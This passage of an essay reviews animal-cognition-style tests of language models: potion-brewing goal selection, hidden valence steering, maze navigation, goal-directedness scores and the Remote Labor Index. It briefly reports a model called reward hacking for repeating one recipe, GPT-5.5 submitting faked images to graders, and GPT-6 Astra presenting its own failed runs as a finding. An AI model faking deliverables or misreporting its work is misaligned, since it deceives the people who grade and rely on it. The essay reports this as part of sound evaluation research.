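A model could also produce a perfect switch by predicting where a person would stop, since its training text includes many descriptions of how much pain people will accept and for what. Keeling and colleagues accept that a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it. Their control removed the pain altogether, which shows that the models understood the points. It would help to add a control with a harmless experience on the same scale, such as a light with a brightness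 from 1 to 10. If a model also gave up points to avoid a bright light, its choices would have little to do with pain.

### Letting the model choose its goal

Another approach is to leave the goal out of the instructions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After 12 practice trials, players had 144 trials in which they chose a potion, tried a recipe and saw whether it worked. The models' prompt explained the game but set no overall aim. The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions. The table leaves out two extra potions that appeared only in the test.

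| | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it again and again. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player gets by knowing one recipe out of six and missing the rest. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. But nobody had asked the model to learn all six recipes, and if the aim is to fill a flask on every trial, repeating a recipe that works is the best plan. The low test score is therefore not a failure to reach a goal. It shows that GPT-5 settled on a narrower goal than most people did. (People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes either, although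 a student in a psychology experiment might suspect that a test is coming.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior is harder to explain. It favored the first potion on the list in every run and usually failed to brew it, which fits neither curiosity nor a wish to succeed. Something about the original wording evidently hindered it, because its success rate rose from 7% to 45% when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same.

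These choices also depended on the set-up. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When prompted to think step by step, it scored 99% while choosing freely but still only 32% in the test, so minimal reasoning doesn't explain the narrow goal. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser, as people had, and tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked.

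A second game tested whether players give up a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Players fill a net with one kind of sea animal and lose its contents if they switch to another kind before it is full. People tend to stick with their choice too long. GPT-5 stuck with its choice even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data.

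### Two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (November 2026), Berg and Kaiser tried to influence a choice without giving any reason for it in the text. Valence is how good or bad a state is. They built a direction from bad to good much as Mráz and Shenk built theirs for time preference. They used first-person passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration, and removed patterns common in neutral text. Adding or subtracting such a direction is called steering.

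The model then "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The experimenters steered it in only one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. Models tended to choose the zone with positive steering and avoid the one with negative steering. But steering had also changed what they wrote, so a model that had described a zone as terrifying could choose the other one from its own description alone.

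To remove this explanation, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and draws on them when it writes later words. This store, called the key-value cache, now differed between conditions even though every visible word was the same. They measured the model's preference as

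margin = log(probability of the steered zone / probability of the other zone),

and compared the margins with and without the hidden steering. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, an open model, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. That takes the model's preference for the steered zone from about 86% to 97%, if only the two names count. It would have picked the same zone either way, but over 160 sessions, stronger steering shifted the margin further in the expected direction.

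Several controls make a general disturbance an unlikely cause:

- Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, centered near zero.
- Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than valence in the five models where the valence effect was clear.
- When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Steering therefore didn't just make one zone's name easier to produce.
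- Most models could still repeat their descriptions accurately, so steering had not simply scrambled their record of the zone.

Five of the seven models showed a robust effect. Of the other two, Qwen3-32B showed an effect only when asked which zone to avoid, and Gemma-3-27B tended to choose against a steered zone regardless of the steering direction.

### Whose experience was it?

A rat that feels good in one chamber of a box will later spend more time there. Psychologists call this conditioned place preference, and it depends on the rat's own experience. Berg and Kaiser tested whether the models' preference also depended on who visited the zones. They rewrote the passages so that a person named Maya made the visits, and steered the model while it processed them. In the three models they tested, the effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times as large as when the visits were its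 own. When the model and Maya both made visits in the same conversation, the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect. But steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, even though Sam had never been to either zone. That change was at least as large as the change in the model's own choice.

The model therefore seems to store something like "this is a good place" instead of "I felt good here". A reader who picks the nicer of two hotels from other people's reviews does something similar. In one respect, the model still did more than follow instructions, because the prompt never stated which zone was better or asked the model to choose the pleasant one.

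The preference appears to come from training. Hidden steering had little effect on an early version of OLMo-2-32B that had only learned to predict text. The effect emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The direction barely changed between versions, so this training probably linked an existing distinction between good and bad to the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser compare this to an animal learning through reward but leave open whether the model experiences anything.

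Another experiment let OLMo-2-32B act on its own state. After steering it for two replies, the experimenters gave it one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" and another that cleared it. The steering then continued unless the model used a tool. The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, weaker negative steering on 21%, random steering on 7% and positive steering on 4 to 5%. It did not seek positive steering reliably more often than it used the tool when no steering had been imposed.

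This looks like an animal escaping something unpleasant, but the evidence is weaker than in the zone experiment. The steering was on while the model decided whether to use the tool, so the steering may have directly made words such as "reset" more likely. The model could also read its own steered replies. Swapping the tools' names would test the first explanation. If the model still cleared negative steering with a tool whose name suggested adding something, the word "reset" couldn't be the reason.

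Clearing the steering also had no downside for the model. Berg and Kaiser describe a related experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which a steered model could press a button to remove a pain-related direction, but doing so worsened its performance on its task. This penalty makes the test more like the animal trade-offs that inspired Keeling and colleagues. Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who compared a model's activity on rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task. The difference aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts, and steering along it changed behavior such as backtracking. This is some evidence that a training signal can draw on the same internal distinction as words about feelings.

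### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

A skeptic could argue that comparing models with animals is uninformative when the models' goals come from instructions. A hungry rat values food before the experiment begins, while a model told to find cheese has no use for it. Telling the model that the cheese is now worthless only replaces one instruction with another, so a devaluation test would measure whether the model can read instructions. Keeling and colleagues note that language models have no bodily needs or survival instinct, which may leave their choices especially open to social and cultural influences in their training text.

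Heyes and Dickinson's definition requires a belief and a desire but places no condition on where the desire comes from. A model doesn't choose its instructions, but the rat didn't choose its hunger either, since the experimenter withheld its food. A courier may not care about a parcel but will still take another street when a bridge is closed, and an observer can learn from the detour how the courier plans.

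For tests of P, the reply is convincing. An instruction to reach the food doesn't include the route around a transparent panel, so an agent that finds the route has worked something out, even if it went only because it was told to. The objection is stronger for U. When the experimenter both sets the goal and announces its new value, the model's behavior can't show that the outcome matters to it apart from the instruction. Only a choice that the instructions don't settle, or one that goes against them, can be evidence of that.

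Keeling and colleagues' models gave up points contrary to their instructions, and Berg and Kaiser's chose a zone without being told which to prefer, but both choices took only one short answer. An experimenter could combine the zones with a detour by making the route to one zone longer, steering the model during visits to that zone, and giving it no instruction about which zone to enter. If the model took the longer route after positive steering and stopped doing so after negative steering, with the same visible text each time, obedience would not explain its choice.

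## What these tests show that agent benchmarks do not

An agent benchmark usually measures how often an agent completes tasks. Animal-style tests use far simpler tasks, so they are worth running only if they show something that a success rate does not.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work agents can do. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, ranging from architecture and product design to game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the original brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the agent passes if most of them judge its work to be at least as good and acceptable to a reasonable client.

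In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, roughly double GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this gain enough to show that the model can do work no earlier model could.

No laboratory task could support that conclusion. A model might solve every detour task in a text grid and still be unable to turn a client's sketch into a floor plan. An agent that passes one of these projects has understood a brief, chosen its tools and kept many steps consistent enough to deliver work a client would pay for. The agent is also unlikely to have memorized the answer, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private.

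The score doesn't show how much of the work the model did by itself. By July 2026 the best result had risen to 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, had also changed the harness. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes how a second agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. A model that tends to stop too early could pass because the second agent keeps it working.

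### One run, scored twice

Suppose an agent has to upload the July sales report to a company's website. It opens a folder of monthly reports, picks the July file and uploads it. It does this correctly in 19 of 20 runs, so it would score 95% on a benchmark.

The July report is also the newest file and the first in the list. The agent may have picked it because of the request, but an agent that ignored the request and always took the newest file would have scored just as well. A matched control keeps the same folder and tools but changes one word of the request, asking for the June report.

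| How the agent picks a file | Asked for July | Asked for June |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | July | June |
| Takes the newest file | July | July |
| Takes the first file in the list | July | July |

If the agent now uploads June in 3 runs and July in 17, the request has little influence on its choice, and the 95% mostly reflects a fixed routine. The experimenter could sort the list differently to find out which routine it is. If the agent instead uploads June in 19 runs, neither routine can explain its success.

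Even then, the agent may just be matching the month in the request to a file name, regardless of what the upload achieves. The experimenter could test this by changing the task to "make sure the July report is on the website" and putting the report there before the run. An agent whose goal is to have the report online has no reason to upload it again if it can see that the report is already there.

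Graders of real work face a similar problem. In one 3D modeling project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model. A grader could detect the deception only by opening the model file and inspecting the shapes, so one who looked only at the images could have counted the project as a success.

### Comparing what a model does with what it can do

To separate how hard a model pursues a goal from how skilled it is, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities:

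goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of each block were noisy, so it could improve its estimates by measuring repeatedly. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block, and Everitt and colleagues used its accuracy to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters, the simulation gives 17, and the model's actual tower is 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as the simulated one.

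Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task, and most scored below 1. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish promptly, so a low score could reflect a competing goal. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and measured the same block again and again, so counting measurements would be a simpler but unreliable way to assess persistence.

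### Mazes of equal difficulty

Arghal and colleagues, who tested whether a useless key would attract a model, also ran a wider set of controls in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, attempted 300 mazes ten times each. They counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. The model made 97.3% correct moves in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Wall density affected accuracy more than maze size did, with 100% correct moves in open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes.

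The researchers then mirrored each maze, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Each change keeps the difficulty the same but requires different moves, so it should expose a model that does well only in certain layouts. They found no significant differences and concluded that the model was responding to the task itself.

But this comparison could miss a simple bias. If the model favors moving right and the goals in the original mazes lay in random directions, mirroring would help the model in some mazes and hurt it in others. These effects would cancel out because the statistical test looks for an overall shift in one direction. It would be better to check whether a maze's score changes more after mirroring than between repeated runs of the same maze.

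The key mazes show more clearly what a success rate can miss. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. They suspect the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained at length that the model must pick up the key before opening a door.

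### Looking for a map inside the model

A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues therefore used one of the decoding programs mentioned earlier to reconstruct the whole maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The program identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

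Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the shortest paths on this reconstructed map. Averaged across maze sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some wrong moves would match the map by chance, and they don't report how many. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map did (86.9% against 82.5%), which suggests that the map is only a rough guide to what the model represents.

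Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from before the model reasoned, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because moves along a corridor tend to repeat. Activity from after the reasoning gave better predictions of the next move but worse predictions of sequences of five or more. The model may represent a rough plan of the route at first and then mainly its next step.

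To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues copied in activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did, but this replaces almost everything the model has computed about the maze or its next move, much like showing it a different maze. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the decoded information and the model's behavior.

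The model could always see the whole maze, so the study doesn't test exploration or memory for hidden places. Arghal and colleagues had tried hiding parts of the maze, but even GPT-5.1 kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, so they couldn't tell whether it lacked ability or was pursuing the goal only weakly.

### Which advantages hold up

Mistakes in an animal-style test can point to a cause, because the experimenter can design the task so that each explanation predicts a different mistake. Failures on the Remote Labor Index reveal less about their causes. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The agent that made the video may have reached the limit of its video tool, lost track of the brief or stopped too soon.

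Close inspection of real work can also reveal why a model failed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research organization. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. An animal-style test can leave a failure unexplained. CheeseBench, for example, doesn't explain why leading models failed to avoid shocks.

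Testing one ability in isolation makes a failure easier to explain, but it can overstate how well a model will work. In tests by Everitt and colleagues, models measured blocks more carefully when measuring was their only task. A model that passes a test of one ability may not use that ability fully in a long project, and a benchmark of whole projects would reveal this.

In CheeseBench, the agent has to discover its goal, whereas the freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index state what the client wants. The index also excludes projects that require talking to the client. But animal-style tests are not the only ones with unstated goals. ARC-AGI-3 also withholds the goal, and its games are not versions of animal experiments. Some office work has unstated standards too. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one, it produced a cluttered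 chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

The advantage of these tests is clearest when something changes partway through a task. A Remote Labor Index project keeps the same brief from start to finish, so an agent can pass without having to abandon a method or a goal. Even a benchmark that includes a change can miss its effect if it records only completion. In Ye's office test, GPT-5.5 still completed most turns after the tools changed, although most of its lookup calls went to tools that no longer worked.

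### Do the scores predict real work?

None of the studies described here compares models' scores on animal-style tests with their performance in real work. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of their main tasks, which suggests that the tasks measured something stable, but every task involved blocks. They think it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to show that their measure has predictive power.

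A correlation between the two kinds of score wouldn't be enough, because newer models are better at most things. Their scores on CheeseBench and the Remote Labor Index would probably rise together even if the tests measured no specific ability in common. A researcher would have to show that adding the animal-style score improves a prediction of the agent-benchmark score made from general benchmarks, which would require many models. With only eight models, as in Everitt and colleagues' study, even a correlation of 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance.

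Animal research also gives reason for caution about generalizing from one test to another. Pheasants' pecking at a transparent cylinder hardly predicted their pecking at a transparent barrier, and those two tests have far more in common than a maze and a freelance project.

High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities. The Remote Labor Index has an advantage here because its tasks are samples of paid work.

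### Controls without animals

A benchmark designer could reply that any good benchmark can include controls like these without drawing on animal research. Arghal and colleagues' study supports this reply. They took the term "cognitive map" from research on navigation, including Tolman's work with rats, but they designed the rotated mazes and the useless key without reference to animal tests. In the sales-report example, too, the control came from asking what else could explain the agent's success.

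Animal research adds experience with controls that failed. Turning the trap upside down in the trap tube was a weaker test of understanding than it looked, because a chimpanzee lost nothing by continuing to avoid the harmless trap. Someone designing agent tests from scratch could easily make the same mistake, for example by counting an unnecessary tool call as a sign of habit when the agent loses nothing by making it.

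Controls also take much less work to create in a maze than in a benchmark of real work. The projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals more than 6,000 hours, and a matched version of each could require another professional to produce a new example for comparison. It would take less work to change one requirement in a few of the briefs, such as the number of bedrooms in a house, and check whether the agent's plans change to match.

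## When a comparison between animals and models is fair

A matched control can show that an agent uploaded the June report because of the request, but not that the agent reached its choice the way a rat or a person would. Claims such as "the model makes the infant's error" or "the model matches rodents" need a further argument about what the two subjects have in common.

### Too little credit and too much

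*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers are repeating debates that animal psychologists had a century ago. Both groups risk denying an ability to a subject that has it (under-attribution) and crediting a subject with an ability it lacks (over-attribution).

The dogs that lost track of hidden food did so because a moving container distracted them. Several other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden food, so concluding from this failure that they can't is under-attribution. Language models' trouble with adding large numbers is similar. A model reads text in chunks called tokens. If it splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, it reads 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 as 890 and 12, so the digits it has to add don't line up. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, and 89 and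 012, which line up correctly. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting from the right can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. A person would never fail for this reason, so a test designed for people doesn't control for it.

The best-known protection against over-attribution is Morgan's canon, the rule that a researcher should not explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one is enough. The British scholar Conwy Lloyd Morgan published it in 1894. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat the movement, although the resulting behavior looked like an understanding of latches.

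Psychologists often take "lower" in Morgan's canon to mean "simpler", although Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that simplicity can favor either a lower or a higher process. Learned associations alone may explain a chimpanzee's behavior with the fewest mental processes, but assuming that chimpanzees share the causal learning of humans, their close relatives, may require fewer evolutionary changes. A narrower version of the canon is easier to defend. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out association as the explanation for its behavior before claiming anything more.

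The narrow form of the canon also suits language models. Models are known to continue familiar text and to copy patterns from their own record, so an experimenter should rule out both before attributing a goal. It is less clear that either process is "lower", because predicting what a frightened person would write may take more knowledge than being frightened does. The canon is therefore reasonable for choosing which explanation to test first, but unreliable for judging which one is true.

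### What a failure shows

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to machines the old distinction between competence, which is what a subject knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

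Researchers could use this distinction to excuse any failure, so they have to name the obstacle and remove it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the ability.

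Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer: give the machine a human limitation, give people the machine's limitation, or give each a task that suits it. The second method changed how researchers saw the failure of image-recognition networks that confidently labeled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a second harness.

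A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) argues that critics hold machines to an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Psychologists made this mistake with apes when they tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Buckner's main example for machines is the complaint that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, which common sense counts as one example. The brain may also replay those views many times during sleep, so Buckner puts the fair count in the tens of thousands. His estimate is probably too high, since successive views are nearly identical,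 but a count of one is clearly too low.

The Animal-AI arena's designers made a similar mistake when they expected near-perfect scores from people, and Bugaud may have made the same one when estimating rodent scores. Buckner's objection is weaker when researchers tested people under matched conditions, as they did with the conservation videos.

### Copies, runs and subjects

Running one model ten times is more like testing one rat ten times, with its memory erased between trials, than like testing ten rats. More runs give a more precise result for that model and prompt, but a study of one model can't support a claim about language models in general. Repeated runs are also a poor substitute for a group of people, because one model's answers usually vary much less than different people's do.

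Copies are more useful for testing causes. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted the learned-helplessness experiments for pairs of identical copies of a small model. In one version, both copies carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in

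2¹⁶ = 65,536

experiments. Two rats never start out identical, so an animal researcher needs groups large enough for individual differences to average out.

### A history made of text, and no childhood

A language model may have read about an experiment, so a correct or human-like response doesn't establish that it worked anything out. Results that forecasts failed to predict avoid this problem, as do differences between conditions with identical text, such as those in Berg and Kaiser's hidden steering. Failures can also be informative. If a model can describe the detour experiment but still drives into the transparent panel, it didn't fail because it lacked the information.

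Biologists can explain similar behavior in different species by common ancestry or by independent evolution, but neither explanation fits a language model. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, so they may have inherited the same mechanism. Scrub jays and cuttlefish separated more than 550 million years ago, yet both seem to remember what food they found or stored, and where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such abilities may have evolved twice because both animals faced a similar problem. A language model has no ancestor in common with any animal, and it didn't arrive at its solutions independently, because it learned from text written by people who had already found them.

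Infants also acquire abilities in a rough order, so the A-not-B error indicates how far an infant has developed. It doesn't indicate this for a model, because models don't follow that order. The models Li and colleagues tested, for example, did better on tool questions than on object permanence. It is therefore a mistake to describe a model as being at the level of an eight-month-old, or to predict its next ability from a child's. Researchers can still compare saved versions of a model to see how its behavior changes during training, as Liu and colleagues did when they measured how often models repeated an old action.

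### No body, and an interface someone else chose

Smith's account of the A-not-B error depends on memories of moving an arm, so a multiple-choice test can't support or refute it. A model also has no body with needs such as hunger, which limits what a test can show about whether the model wants the outcome.

Experiments can still test how a subject uses information. Firestone points out that researchers studying how subjects learn from reward give rodents water, children stickers and adults money, because identical rewards would make the comparison worse. Schulz and Scheuber make a similar argument about helplessness: a rat can learn from a shock it can't stop, and an agent from a failure it can't prevent, that its actions make no difference. They acknowledge that they assume this equivalence and that their criteria don't test it.

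The choice of apparatus can change an animal's score, as a wider trap tube did for apes. But a rat uses its own eyes and memory in any maze, whereas a harness can determine how much a model sees and remembers. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists tools, memory and system instructions among the features that can substantially change how an artificial agent appears. A single score from one harness therefore isn't enough to rank a model against a species. Comparing a model's scores in two conditions within the same harness is more reliable, unless the model fails or passes nearly everything in both.

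### Three criteria for a shared process

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for deciding whether a state in a machine corresponds to a psychological process in people. They wrote them for psychiatric claims, but the criteria also suit claims about goals and habits.

- *Cause*: the machine's history must have changed it. The researcher compares it with an identical copy that didn't have that history, and checks whether the change survives in a new conversation.
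- *Alternatives*: nothing other than a shared process should explain the change. Other explanations include extrapolation from the training text, playing a character, and general damage from further training.
- *Correspondence*: the change must fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

Learned helplessness shows why the third criterion is necessary. The animals' passivity resembled human depression, but researchers couldn't use that resemblance to choose between the two explanations described earlier. They needed the experiment that silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, for which the explanations predicted different results. If a language model gave up after repeated failures, its behavior would be just as ambiguous.

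Schulz's paired copies provide good evidence on the first criterion. In a version where the copies chose their own answers, those trained without a reward signal later learned about as fast as those with uncontrollable rewards. The difference therefore seems to come from a benefit of having control rather than harm from lacking it. But Schulz didn't run a told copy, which would read about the history instead of training on it, so extrapolation from text could still explain the results.

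Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies, including Schulz's. The table shows how many studies received each rating.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The second criterion did not apply to one study. No study ran a forecast or a told copy, but in nine of them extrapolation from training text could not explain the results, because the agents had never trained on text or every condition used the same input. In 12 of the 13 contradicted studies, a description, an instruction or a change to the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Two language models rated the studies and agreed closely on most of the classifications, but less on the second criterion. No human coder checked their ratings.

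The goal experiments have similar gaps. Liu and colleagues compared models before and after training, which gives good evidence that training made old actions persist. But they didn't run a told copy or test whether the actions persisted because of a strong habit or weak control by the goal. Berg and Kaiser used identical text, which rules out extrapolation from the visible input, but they didn't test rival theories of how an animal comes to prefer a place.

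### Are shared mistakes better evidence than shared successes?

Suppose two people each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have about four in common. If they have 16 in common, they probably approach the questions in a similar way. Two people who both score 100% could be using different methods. Signature testing relies on this reasoning. But a language model could make human mistakes because it learned from text that contains them, so a shared mistake is strong evidence of a shared process only if the model is unlikely to have picked it up from text.

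Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments. For each experiment, they calculated R², the squared correlation between the average human and model answers to each question. R² is 1 when the two sets of answers have a perfect linear relationship. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Between two groups of people, R² was 0.92 to 0.95.

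Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain why the models differed from people. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, not a statistically reliable difference. Many of the other experiments asked for judgments with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so CogGym mostly measures how closely models' judgments match people's, rather than whether the two make the same mistakes.

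R² can also be misleading, because a model whose ratings were exactly the reverse of people's would score 1. Wu and colleagues' second measure, which compares the full spread of answers, would detect the reversal. They also checked whether models recognized the experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact source paper for 29 of the 175 experiments, but its recall of the titles had no significant relation to how closely it matched people.

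Gemini's fit was lowest on physical reasoning (0.33 for images and 0.24 for video), the topic closest to detours and trap tubes. This is evidence that Gemini differs from people, although trouble reading the videos may explain some of the difference. CogGym doesn't yet include tasks in which a subject's response changes what happens next, so it can't show whether a model makes the same mistakes as an animal on a detour or after outcome devaluation.

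### Keep the animal tests or start again?

The strongest argument for designing new tests is that a score on a borrowed one may not mean the same thing for a model. *Position* (2025) argues that psychologists calibrate human tests on a human population, and that reading a model's score as a measure of the same trait is an "ontological error". The same objection applies to comparing a model's score with a rodent's success rate or the age at which infants pass a test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can study existing tests and build in the solutions, and recommends measuring how well a system acquires new skills. A borrowed test may also miss what is distinctive about a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that AI systems will have cognitive processes that people don't, and an experiment designed for rats is unlikely to reveal them.

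But a new test would also have to measure what its designers say it measures. If they call a model goal-directed, they need a definition, and the one Heyes and Dickinson defended is precise enough to test in both rats and models. Researchers also can't use a model-only test to find out whether very different systems can have the same cognitive abilities, which is the question that interests Voudouris and colleagues.

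The calibration objection is convincing against comparisons of scores, such as CheeseBench's comparison of models with rodents. It is much weaker against outcome devaluation, which needs no average rat's score because it compares how the same subject behaves when the outcome is valuable and when it is worthless.
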